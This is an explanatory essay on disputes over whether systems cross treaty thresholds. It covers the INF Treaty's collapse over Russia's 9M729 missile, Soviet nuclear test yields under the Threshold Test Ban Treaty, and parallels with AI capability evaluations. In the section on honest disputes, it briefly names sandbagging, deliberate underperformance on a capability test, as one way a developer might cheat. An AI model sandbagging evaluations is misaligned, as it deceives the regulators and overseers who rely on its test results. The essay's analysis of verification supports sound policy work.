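# Disputes over whether a system crosses a treaty threshold, from arms control to AI

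## What can parties disagree about when a treaty sets a threshold?

A threshold is a line in an agreement that, when a system crosses it, triggers a ban or a duty or makes the system count towards a limit. Arms control depends on thresholds. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the displacement of the main naval powers' warships. The United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, they gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Researchers have since proposed similar thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI), and some AI companies have set their own.

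A classification dispute is a disagreement over whether a system falls on the restricted side of a threshold. For example, one government may think a missile can fly farther than the treaty allows, or one laboratory may find an AI model more dangerous than another laboratory does. Some of these disputes end in a technical fix that few people outside the negotiations hear about, but the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile ended the INF Treaty.

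### Why the measured quantity is usually a proxy

A numerical threshold leaves parties less to disagree about than a qualitative one. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, trace many of the early compliance complaints between Washington and Moscow to vague treaty language. The draft AI treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses numerical caps partly to avoid disputes over how to read a qualitative phrase. For example, governments would interpret a ban on "dangerously powerful" models in different ways.

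A treaty's threshold usually measures a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what worries the parties. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, for example, each feared that the other would build a missile defence covering its whole territory. A large radar deep inside the country could help guide the interceptors. Because a radar's purpose is hard to observe but its position is easy to photograph, the two governments agreed to put their large early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union broke this rule by building one near Krasnoyarsk, in the interior of Siberia, although Podvig and Woolf judge that the radar was unsuitable for guiding interceptors.

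How easily weapons can be verified also affects which ones a treaty limits. O'Neill (1991) observes in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that negotiators tended to start with the weapons easiest to verify and leave others, such as sea-launched cruise missiles, for later.

AI agreements face the same trade-off. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they propose limiting training computation instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two reasons this proxy may not last. Better algorithms will probably let developers reach dangerous abilities with less computation, and much of the danger will probably come from what people do with a model after the main training run. A test score is closer to the real concern, but it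 is still a proxy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a rule about a benchmark score may fail to capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities. For example, a model could fail a set of practice computer break-ins and still help a skilled criminal, or pass them and be useless against a well-defended bank.

### The terms behind an AI threshold

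An AI model is a computer program, and nearly all current models learn from data. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat window or content filters.

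A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it usually does. The score depends partly on who runs the test, whereas a kiloton is the same quantity whoever measures it. A model may need help to perform its best, and elicitation is the effort testers put into getting that performance, through prompts, tools, time or further training. The test setup is everything around the model during the evaluation, including the software, tools, limits and scoring rules. It also includes how much computation the model may use, and Bengio and colleagues explain that many models solve harder problems when they can use more before answering.

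Some AI companies already use capability thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that promise certain protections if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. These frameworks are mostly voluntary and bind no state, but they provide practical experience in judging whether a model crosses a capability threshold.

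### Four kinds of disagreement

Suppose countries A and B sign an agreement on hacking that bars both from deploying any AI model that scores above 50 on a test of 100 practice break-ins. A company in B then releases a model called Heron. B's testers report a score of 46, but A's testers report 57. The two governments can disagree about what the treaty's words cover, what Heron's score is, which systems count, and what should happen if a system crosses the threshold.

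The parties may disagree only about what the treaty's words mean. B tested Heron alone, while A tested it with software that lets it run programs and keep notes. B is right if "model" means the bare model, and A is right if it means the complete system. Further testing would not help, because both sides can accept both scores. The parties could also disagree about the meaning of "deploy" if the company had kept Heron for its own staff. The Soviet Union tried a similar argument about its Krasnoyarsk radar, offering a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have made the radar legal. Careful drafting reduces the problem but does not remove it. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and could include spellcheckers, but they fear that a narrow one would encourage developers to invent a kind of AI that falls outside it.

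Suppose A and B agree on what every word means, including that the test covers Heron with its extra software. They may still report 46 and 57, because A's team spent three months on elicitation and B's team spent a week. They disagree about the value, which is a question of fact. O'Neill uses "ambiguity" only for uncertainty about the facts of compliance and sets aside fuzzy treaty language. In practice, disputes over facts and wording can overlap, since a treaty may name a quantity without fixing how to measure it. Podvig and Woolf call the INF Treaty's definition of a cruise missile's range "rather vague". Using a physical quantity doesn't guarantee agreement either. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States was still running experiments in 2026 to get better at detecting the kind of secret nuclear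 test China is accused of conducting.

Sometimes a test gives no usable value. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added extra safeguards when they released models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon.

Parties can also disagree about whether a system is new or a version of one already tested. Suppose B accepts Heron's score of 57, withdraws Heron and releases Heron 2, which differs only by two weeks of further training. B says Heron 2 is a new model with no score yet, while A says it is still Heron. START, the 1991 strategic arms treaty, provides a close precedent. It prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile and required any new type to differ substantially from the old ones. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads and declared it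 a new type, the RS-24. According to Podvig and Woolf, the two missiles were essentially identical. The American government chose not to contest this, and the two sides agreed to tell the missiles apart by a red box on the RS-24's container. Such questions are more common with software because anyone who holds a model's weights can copy and alter it cheaply. Scher and colleagues address part of this problem by setting a separate, lower limit for further training of models that predate their agreement.

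Finally, the parties may agree that Heron crosses the threshold but disagree about what B must do. A wants the company to delete the model, while B offers to block hacking requests. What B must do depends largely on the type of threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for AI agreements, distinguishes strict thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Even when a treaty prohibits something outright, the parties can disagree about the remedy. The Soviet Union at one point suggested freezing construction at Krasnoyarsk or converting the radar to another use, but the United States insisted that it be dismantled.

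Governments have also disagreed about how much small violations matter. O'Neill contrasts the Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations, which wanted enough warning to respond to militarily significant cheating, with the Reagan administration, which demanded strict compliance with every provision. International bodies may be unable to impose an answer. The International Atomic Energy Agency can only refer a suspected violator to the UN Security Council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*), and the joint commission under START decided by consensus, so either side could block a ruling against itself.

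An accused government can make several defences at once. B can argue that Heron is not a "model" under the agreement, that if it is one, it scores 46, that the score of 57 came from a research version, and that its safeguards are enough in any case. Each claim needs a different kind of answer, and a joint retest would settle only one of them.

### False alarms and missed violations

Each of the two nuclear superpowers monitored the other through its national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and intelligence) and decided for itself whether the other was complying, with no neutral body to settle disputes. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, dates the term "national technical means" to the ABM Treaty and notes that many states without such equipment found the arrangement highly unsatisfactory. AI adds a difficulty for every state, because satellite photographs of a data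 centre don't show a system's test scores.

Any method of checking can produce a false alarm, which is a finding that a compliant party has crossed the threshold, or a missed violation, which is a finding that a violating party has stayed under it. Chance alone can cause either error. If Heron had an even chance on each of the 100 break-ins, independently of the others, its score would fall between 40 and 60 in roughly nineteen runs out of twenty. A could demand a score of 60 before accusing anyone, which would reduce false alarms but increase missed violations. O'Neill points out that an inspector could catch every violation by always declaring one, but the inspector would then also accuse every compliant party, and the treaty would collapse.

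O'Neill also shows why two sensible people can read the same evidence differently. Let *p* be the probability that an observer gave to a violation before seeing the evidence, and let *L* be the strength of the evidence: how many times likelier it is if the other side cheated than if it complied. The probability of a violation after seeing the evidence is then

*pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose A's score of 57 is four times as likely if B broke the agreement as if B complied. Two analysts can both reason correctly from that score and still disagree because they started with different estimates. An analyst who first put the chance of a violation at 10 percent would raise it to 31 percent, while one who started at 60 percent would raise it to 86 percent.

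Parties may also disagree about whether to accuse, because they weigh the harm from errors differently. In O'Neill's model, a government should accuse when doing so has a higher expected value than staying silent. If a wrongful accusation does harm *c* and silence about a real violation does harm *m*, each compared with the right decision, the government should accuse when the probability of a violation is above *c* / (*c* + *m*). A government that values the agreement highly might set *c* at three times *m* and accuse only above 75 percent. One that cares little for the agreement and fears the weapon might set *m* at three times *c* and accuse above 25 percent. Both would accuse on the 86 percent estimate, but only the second would accuse on the 31 percent one.

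A better test does not always make the observer more certain. A country that knows it faces a good test is less likely to cheat, so a suspicious result becomes harder to believe. Suppose a suspicious result from the better test is six times more likely if the country is violating the treaty than if it is complying, but knowing the country faces this test lowers a suspicious analyst's starting estimate of a violation from 60 percent to 20 percent. After a suspicious result, the analyst's estimate rises to only 60 percent, compared with 86 percent under the weaker test. O'Neill concludes that governments should judge verification by how well it deters cheating and avoids false alarms, not by how certain it makes them feel.

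### Honest disputes, cheating and pretexts

B may sincerely believe that its score of 46 is correct. It may also have cheated, for instance by sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a capability evaluation). Or A may be using the 57 as a pretext because its own next model will score 70 and it wants to leave the agreement while B takes the blame. In all three cases, the public would see much the same thing: two scores, an accusation and a denial.

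An accusation can also be both sincere and politically useful. The Krasnoyarsk radar did violate the ABM Treaty, and Soviet leaders eventually admitted it, though their planners had apparently chosen the site for convenience. The accusation was still useful to the Reagan administration, which made it public shortly after unveiling a missile defence programme that was itself incompatible with the treaty. Silence can serve a political purpose too, as the American decision not to challenge the RS-24 shows. Podvig and Woolf describe compliance assessments as "almost always a matter of judgment", and add that politics sometimes determines the result.

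Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking that judgment. A government that publishes its evidence may reveal how it got it, and the United States never made its proof about the 9M729 public. In the Heron case, an independent expert would want to see the model and the 100 break-ins, but the company has commercial reasons to guard the model. A also has a reason to guard the tasks, because Baker and colleagues note that showing test questions to the party being tested could make it easier to cheat.

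## How did a dispute over one missile's range end the INF Treaty?

The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, after the United States and Russia had argued for six years over whether one Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, could fly 500 kilometres. Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, but American intelligence agencies had concluded that it could fly much farther. The two governments never agreed on the range or how to measure it, and the United States withdrew.

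The treaty had removed a whole class of weapons from Europe. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The ban covered both conventional and nuclear missiles, but only ground-launched ones, whose launchers are mobile and fairly easy to hide, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Ships and aircraft could still carry missiles of any range, and that exemption became central to the dispute.

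### How the treaty defined a missile's range

The INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) applied its 500-kilometre threshold to a missile's "range capability". For a ballistic missile, which burns its engines briefly and then coasts along an arc, this was the longest distance it had flown in a test. For a cruise missile, which flies under power on small wings, it was the greatest distance the missile could cover in its "standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along the earth's surface from launch to impact. If one missile fell under the ban, so did every missile of that type and every launcher of the type that had fired it.

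The rule for ballistic missiles depended on flight records, which made it fairly easy to check but also gave developers a way to avoid it. In May 2012 Russia flew a ballistic missile called the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres, which put it above the treaty's upper limit of 5,500 kilometres. Russia then flew it twice to about 2,050 kilometres. The United States never declared the missile a violation, although some analysts suspected that Russia had designed it for targets at intermediate range. American officials had known about this gap since 1988, when their lead negotiator, Maynard Glitman, told the Senate that a single test beyond the upper limit would take a missile out of the treaty.

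The cruise missile rule depended on what a missile could do, whether or not anyone had seen it do so. For a missile that cruises at a steady speed, a rough estimate is

range = speed × fuel carried ÷ fuel burned per hour.

A missile that flies at 800 kilometres an hour and burns 200 kilograms of fuel an hour will cover 1,600 kilometres on 400 kilograms of fuel, but only 400 kilometres on 100 kilograms. A heavier warhead also shortens the range, because the engine burns more fuel to keep the extra weight in the air. The Congressional Research Service adds that altitude and route affect the distance, and that a cruise missile can turn in flight or come down early. One observed flight of a missile would therefore probably not be enough to estimate its maximum range. Analysts would also want to know its weight and fuel capacity.

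A test flight can therefore prove that a missile can fly a given distance, but not that it can't fly farther. A missile that flew 400 kilometres in a test might still be able to fly 1,000. Capability evaluations of AI models have the same problem, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better elicitation.

### Two series of tests

Russia began testing a new cruise missile in 2008 at Kapustin Yar, a test site in the west of the country. Long flights from there could be legal, because the treaty let each side test sea-launched and air-launched missiles from land if it used a fixed launcher that was only for tests and looked different from the launchers of ground-based missiles. Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States initially had no reason to rule out a naval or air-launched missile. It learned only later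 in the tests that the missile was ground-launched.

Daniel Coats, who then headed the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, gave the fullest public account in a November 2018 press briefing. ODNI published the text as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. He said Russia first ran a series of tests in which the 9M729 flew "well over" 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then a second series in which the same missile flew less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher.

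Each series of tests could have been legal on its own. The treaty allowed a missile meant for ships to be tested to 2,000 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and it allowed a missile with a maximum range of 400 kilometres to be launched from any truck. To prove a violation, the United States had to show that both series used the same missile. It also had to show that Russia meant to base that missile on land, because the exception for fixed test launchers covered only missiles not meant for land basing.

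Coats believed that Russia had arranged the tests to disguise what it was doing, and that it expected tests of similar but permitted missiles at the same site to provide cover. A later State Department compliance report, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, accused Russia of trying to "covertly exploit a treaty exception". The department also treated Russia's failure to explain the tests as relevant context. That failure is suspicious, but it can't establish the missile's range.

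### What Washington kept secret

The Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011 and first raised them with Russia in May 2013. It briefed NATO allies in January 2014. In July 2014 the State Department publicly declared Russia in violation, without naming the missile or giving any evidence.

The United States gave Russia more detail in private. By 2017 it had provided Russia's own designation for the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that built the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. Russia still complained that it had received no proof. Coats said that Russia kept demanding details to find out how the United States had detected the violation. That is plausible, but an innocent government facing a vague charge would also have asked for details.

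Washington kept the missile's name secret, so outside experts spent years trying to work out which one it meant. Some suspected the 9M728, an older cruise missile also known as the R-500. Others suspected the RS-26, or a naval missile that Russia had fired from the wrong kind of launcher, which would have been a much smaller offence than building a banned weapon. Without the name, nobody outside government could check the accusation, and Russia could avoid acknowledging that the missile existed. Russia acknowledged the 9M729 only after the Trump administration published the name in November 2017, and then said that the missile's range was legal.

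The delay also led two senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, to ask in 2014 whether the administration had kept quiet to protect the Senate's approval of New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service explains the delay differently, saying that analysts probably needed data from many launches before they could be confident. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) similarly suggests that Coats's account partly explains why the Obama administration released no "smoking gun". If Coats was right, no single launch would have proved the violation.

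The United States had named the missile, but it did not publicly dispute Russia's claim that the missile had never flown to a banned range until Coats did so in late November 2018. President Trump had announced more than a month earlier that the United States would leave the treaty, so the best public argument for the accusation came too late to persuade anyone before the decision. Coats did not release the flight data. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile analyst, infers in *The Moratorium That Was None* (2025) that the evidence included satellite images and intercepted telemetry, the data a missile transmits during flight.

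### Russia's explanation

Russia described the 9M729 as an improved version of the 9M728. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said in November 2018 that Russia had fired the 9M729 to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres.

On 23 January 2019 the Russian defence ministry displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists. *Russian MoD details 9M729 GLCM* (Fediushko, 2019) reports that Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveevskiy said there that the two missiles had the same booster, engine and fuel load, but the 9M729 had a heavier warhead and better guidance, which made its container 53 centimetres longer. He said the extra weight slightly reduced its range. He added that the factory supplied the missile in a sealed container, so troops could not refuel it in the field.

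The explanation is consistent with the physics only if the fuel load was the same, which a closed canister could not show. Officials from the United States and other NATO countries stayed away from the display, calling it a public relations event, and American officials pointed out that a stationary canister does not reveal a missile's range in flight. The September 2017 flight was weak evidence too, since a missile with a much longer range could also have landed after 480 kilometres. The explanation also did not account for the long flights from a fixed launcher, and according to ODNI, Russia refused to answer questions about them.

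### Russia's counter-charges

Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty with target missiles, armed drones and the Mk 41 launcher. The US Defense Department reviewed these programmes and found no violation. In September 2014 American officials explained their legal reasoning to Russia, but Russia continued to press all three complaints.

The United States tests its missile defences against target rockets, some of which use engines from retired ballistic missiles. One of these targets, the Hera, flew about 1,000 kilometres. The treaty allowed research rockets with ranges in the banned band if they used existing types of booster stage, but not stages from the missiles the treaty eliminated. They could be used only to test objects other than the boosters themselves, and they had to fly from fixed launchers at declared sites. The disagreement was about whether the American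 targets met these conditions.

The complaint about drones concerned the treaty's wording. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and the ban covered ground-launched ones that deliver weapons. An armed drone fits that description. But the treaty measured a cruise missile's range to its "point of impact", which suggests a vehicle that does not come back, and a drone normally does.

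The Mk 41 complaint was more serious. US Navy ships fire many kinds of missile from this launcher, and the United States installed a version on land in Romania for Aegis Ashore, a missile defence system that became operational there in May 2016. Russia argued that the Romanian launchers could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which were legal at sea but would have been illegal on land. American officials denied this. As with the 9M729, the answer depended on features that nobody could see from outside.

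Later events gave Russia's concern some support. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, describes Typhon, an American ground-based system that uses a variant of the Mk 41 and can launch Tomahawks. The US Army deployed Typhon after the treaty had ended, so the deployment did not violate it. Typhon shows that engineers could adapt the Mk 41 to fire Tomahawks from land, but not that the launchers in Romania could fire them.

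### The Special Verification Commission and the American withdrawal

The treaty set up the Special Verification Commission, a standing body in which the parties could discuss compliance in private. Either side could call a meeting to "resolve questions relating to compliance" and agree on new measures. The article that created the commission gave it no inspectors and no procedure for ruling against a party.

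In October 2016, more than two years after publicly accusing Russia, the United States called a meeting of the commission. The commission met that November, and each side raised its complaints, but they made no progress. By December Russia had begun deploying the missile. The United States requested another meeting, which took place in Geneva from 12 to 14 December 2017. The participants agreed that the treaty was important and that they would work to preserve it, but Russia again denied that it had tested the 9M729 to a banned range. According to The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, a republished version of Hoffmann's analysis, the two governments discussed the missile more than 30 times.

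The treaty's inspections could not help either, because they had ended in May 2001, years before the first 9M729 test, and had covered only listed sites. The negotiators had designed them mainly to confirm that the old missiles were destroyed and that neither side was building more. Inspecting a new missile would have required a new agreement.

In January 2019, according to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach a banned range if the United States demonstrated that its launchers in Romania could not fire banned cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment. Andrea Thompson, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, argued that an inspection could not confirm how far the missile could fly.

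She was right about a simple display, but engineers allowed to measure the fuel tank and examine the engine could probably have told a 480-kilometre missile from one with several times that range. Even that would not have settled whether the missile Russia showed them was the same one it had tested and deployed. A government that trusted its own intelligence about the earlier flights had little reason to accept one specimen as proof that Russia had complied.

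By then the United States had already decided to leave. In December 2017 the Trump administration had responded to the missile with diplomacy, economic measures against organisations involved in it, and research into an American equivalent. On 20 October 2018 Trump announced the withdrawal, citing Russia's violation and China's build-up of intermediate-range missiles outside the treaty. Russia's former defence minister Sergei Ivanov had told his American counterpart in 2007 that Moscow also wanted to leave, so that it could deploy such missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China.

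In December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. The United States suspended its obligations and gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, and Russia suspended its participation the same day. The treaty allowed either party to leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Each party judged this for itself, so the United States did not need anyone else to confirm the 9M729's range.

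### Evidence since the treaty ended

After the withdrawal, President Vladimir Putin promised not to deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO governments rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In October 2020 Putin also proposed mutual inspections. Russia would show that it had no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic coast, and in return would inspect the Aegis Ashore sites in Romania and Poland. These inspections would have checked the missile's location, not its range. On 4 August 2025 Russia ended its moratorium, citing American deployments such as Typhon in the Philippines.

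In an analysis published that month, Hoffmann tested Russia's claim using its own figures. He estimated the 9M729's length at 6.73 metres by adding the extra 53 centimetres to the 6.2-metre length of a related naval missile. From a diagram published by Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, he estimated that the missile had room for 433 litres of fuel, or about 407 kilograms. Published engine data implied that it would burn about 188 kilograms an hour at 800 kilometres an hour, so it could fly for 2.16 hours and cover about 1,728 kilometres. On the same assumptions, flying the 480 kilometres Russia claimed would take about 113 kilograms of fuel, little more than a quarter of the tank.

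The size of the tank is the weakest part of this calculation, since Hoffmann had to infer the inside of the missile from an outline. He does not claim to know the exact range, but the 9M729 would have been legal only if his estimate were more than three times the true figure. Other estimates are higher, including one from CSIS, a Washington research institute, whose *9M729 (SSC-8)* gives a range of 2,500 kilometres.

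Hoffmann thinks the older 9M728 may also have been able to fly well over 500 kilometres. The United States never accused Russia of a violation over that missile, and he suggests this was probably because Russia never tested it beyond the limit. The lack of such a test should not have mattered, because the treaty's threshold applied to how far a cruise missile could fly, but in practice observed flights seem to have mattered more.

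Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports the American claim about range. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had been using the 9M729. Another Ukrainian official told Reuters that Russia had launched it 23 times since 21 August, and twice in 2022. One of the missiles hit the village of Lapaiivka, near Lviv, on 5 October. Balmforth (2026) reports in *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse* that, according to Ukrainian prosecutors, it flew more than 1,200 kilometres. Fragments from several strikes were marked 9M729, and analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes thought the debris was highly likely to be from that missile. Balmforth also reports at least four more launches on 17 February 2026.

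Ukraine has an interest in portraying Russia as a treaty violator, and Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs of the debris were taken. But Lapaiivka, the site of the October strike, is more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory, so a 9M729 fired from anywhere in Russia would have had to exceed the old limit to reach it. Only a launch from Belarus, which is much closer, would weaken that conclusion.

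A flight in 2025 does not show what the missile could do in 2018, because Russia was free to modify it once the treaty ended. But Hoffmann calculated a banned range from the dimensions that Russia gave in 2019, without assuming any later modification. His calculation and the strikes make it very likely that the United States was right about the range. They cannot confirm Coats's account of the two test series, which still depends on secret evidence, and they have no bearing on the launchers in Romania.

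Experts also disagree over what the strikes show about Russia's later conduct. Pavel Podvig, in a post reproduced in The War Zone's *Russia's Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025), pointed out that the regular launches began 17 days after Russia lifted its moratorium, and concluded that the moratorium had been real. Hoffmann considers the moratorium meaningless, because Russia had already fielded the missile when it announced the moratorium. William Alberque, a fellow at the Pacific Forum research institute, thinks experts who questioned the American accusation should now apologise. In 2019, however, those experts had no published flight data to check the accusation against.

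## How have states settled disputes over a measured value?

In August and September 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union exploded two nuclear devices, one in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan, while scientists from both countries measured each blast. The two governments hoped to end a decade-old argument about the size of Soviet nuclear tests. As in the later dispute over the 9M729 missile, Washington had accused Moscow of crossing a numerical threshold and Moscow maintained that it was complying, but in this case the two sides agreed on how to measure.

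### How seismologists estimate a bomb's yield

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty set a limit of 150 kilotons, more than eleven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they had observed the limit since 1976, although the US Senate had not approved the treaty. American analysts had no instruments at the Soviet test sites, so they estimated yields mainly from the seismic waves the explosions produced.

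The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, explains how analysts estimate a yield from those waves. They measure the height of a wave on a station's recording, then correct it for distance and for the ground beneath the station. They express the result as a magnitude, on a logarithmic scale where each extra unit means a wave ten times as high. They then average the magnitudes from many stations and convert the average into kilotons with a formula fitted to explosions of known yield.

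American analysts had calibrated their formula for Nevada, where the rock deep underground is unusually hot and possibly partly molten. Hot rock absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the pressure waves that travel through the earth's interior. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits P waves well. A bomb exploded there therefore produces a larger signal at distant stations than the same bomb exploded in Nevada.

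Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give a formula for each site, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A lawful 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An analyst who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get log *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.67, a yield of about 470 kilotons, which is more than three times the legal limit.

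Analysts can allow for the difference in geology by subtracting a correction from the Soviet magnitude before they use the Nevada formula. The result depends heavily on the size of that correction, as the same lawful 150-kiloton test shows:

| Correction to the magnitude | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 173 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 130 kilotons |

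An error of 0.1 unit changes the estimate by about a third. Washington and its critics disagreed largely over whether the correction should be 0.2 or closer to 0.4.

### Accusations against the Soviet Union

The largest Soviet tests had magnitudes of about 5.8 just after the limit took effect, rising to 6.2 over the following years. An explosion of magnitude 6.2 in Nevada would have yielded 600 to 700 kilotons.

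The US government introduced a correction for geology in 1977. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents this as a way for the Carter administration to avoid confronting Moscow, because tests that had looked like 300 kilotons now fell within the limit. The timing of the correction doesn't show whether it was right, though the suspicion is understandable because the government changed its method after getting an awkward result.

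Jack Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, and Gerald Marsh, a defence analyst at Argonne National Laboratory, make the opposite complaint in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (1987). They argue that the government chose a correction of 0.2 when the evidence already supported at least 0.4, and they blame this choice for the Reagan administration's claims of Soviet cheating. In March 1987 the administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation" of the treaty.

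Evernden and Marsh checked the correction with a different kind of wave. Rayleigh waves travel along the earth's surface and mostly avoid the hot rock under Nevada, so one formula can estimate yields from them at hard-rock sites anywhere. For 33 Soviet explosions, the Nevada formula for P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the Rayleigh waves did. A correction of 0.45 made the two methods agree at Semipalatinsk.

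Hot rock both slows and weakens P waves, so their arrival times show roughly how much strength they have lost. For decades the Soviet Union had published arrival times from several stations, including one at Semipalatinsk, and these also implied a correction of 0.45.

Another check on the correction compared test yields with the Soviet arsenal. American intelligence estimated that several new Soviet missiles carried warheads of 300 to 600 kilotons. With a correction of 0.2, the Soviet Union seemed to have done little testing in that range before the limit took effect. Five tests appeared to fall at 600 to 800 kilotons, a size for which it had no known warhead. A correction of 0.35 to 0.4 moved those five tests into the expected range. This argument is weaker than the seismic ones because it holds only if Soviet designers tested the warheads at full yield.

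Even the critics' own figures put some Soviet tests above the 150-kiloton limit. Using a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh estimated that several of the largest tests since 1978 had averaged about 175 kilotons. They expected some detail of the local geology to explain the excess and argued that testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150 would have brought no technical advantage. The formulas in Khalturin and colleagues imply a correction of 0.4 at the legal limit, which is twice the figure Evernden and Marsh attribute to the government and slightly below their own.

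Measurement error alone could have produced some of the high readings. If a country tests repeatedly at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, roughly half of its tests will appear to exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have estimated yields above the limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it.

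The official American figure for the uncertainty was a factor of two, meaning that in 95 cases out of 100 the true yield would lie between half the estimate and twice the estimate. A country cheating with 300-kiloton tests could not rely on low estimates, because it could not predict whether the random error in a given test would help or harm it. Each such test would have an even chance of producing an estimate above 300 kilotons, whereas a lawful test at the 150-kiloton limit would do so only about one time in forty. After five illegal tests at 300 kilotons, the chance that none of the estimates had exceeded 300 kilotons would be 1 in 32.

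Combining methods also reduces random error. Three independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, give a joint estimate uncertain by a factor of 1.5. Repeating or averaging measurements does not remove a systematic error, such as a wrong correction for geology, because the error pushes every estimate in the same direction. Analysts needed to record an explosion of known yield at the Soviet site to remove that error.

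### The Joint Verification Experiment

The treaty's negotiators had foreseen this need. Under the original protocol, each side would hand over geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area. These data could have helped American analysts measure Soviet yields, but the exchange would begin only after ratification, and the Senate withheld its consent partly because the analysts could not measure those yields with enough confidence.

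The protocol also gave neither side a way to check the yields the other reported. A dispute in 1960 shows why this mattered. Soviet negotiators said that a chemical explosion of 660 tons had produced as strong a seismic signal as a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to believe them because "they have not given any confirmatory details". Khalturin and colleagues point out that the two countries' different geology makes the Soviet statement understandable. The statement was an early clue to the error in the Nevada formula, but the Americans had no reason to trust it.

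The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of Soviet nuclear tests on site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole beside the one holding the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments on the surface record how fast the cable shortens, and analysts calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the surrounding rock. For tests above 50 kilotons, the stated uncertainty was a factor of 1.3.

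CORRTEX required the host country to announce each test and admit foreign staff and equipment, and it could not detect a secret test elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could become about as accurate as CORRTEX once analysts had calibrated the Soviet site. CORRTEX could supply that calibration, so the two governments could begin with the same experiment even if they preferred different methods for routine use.

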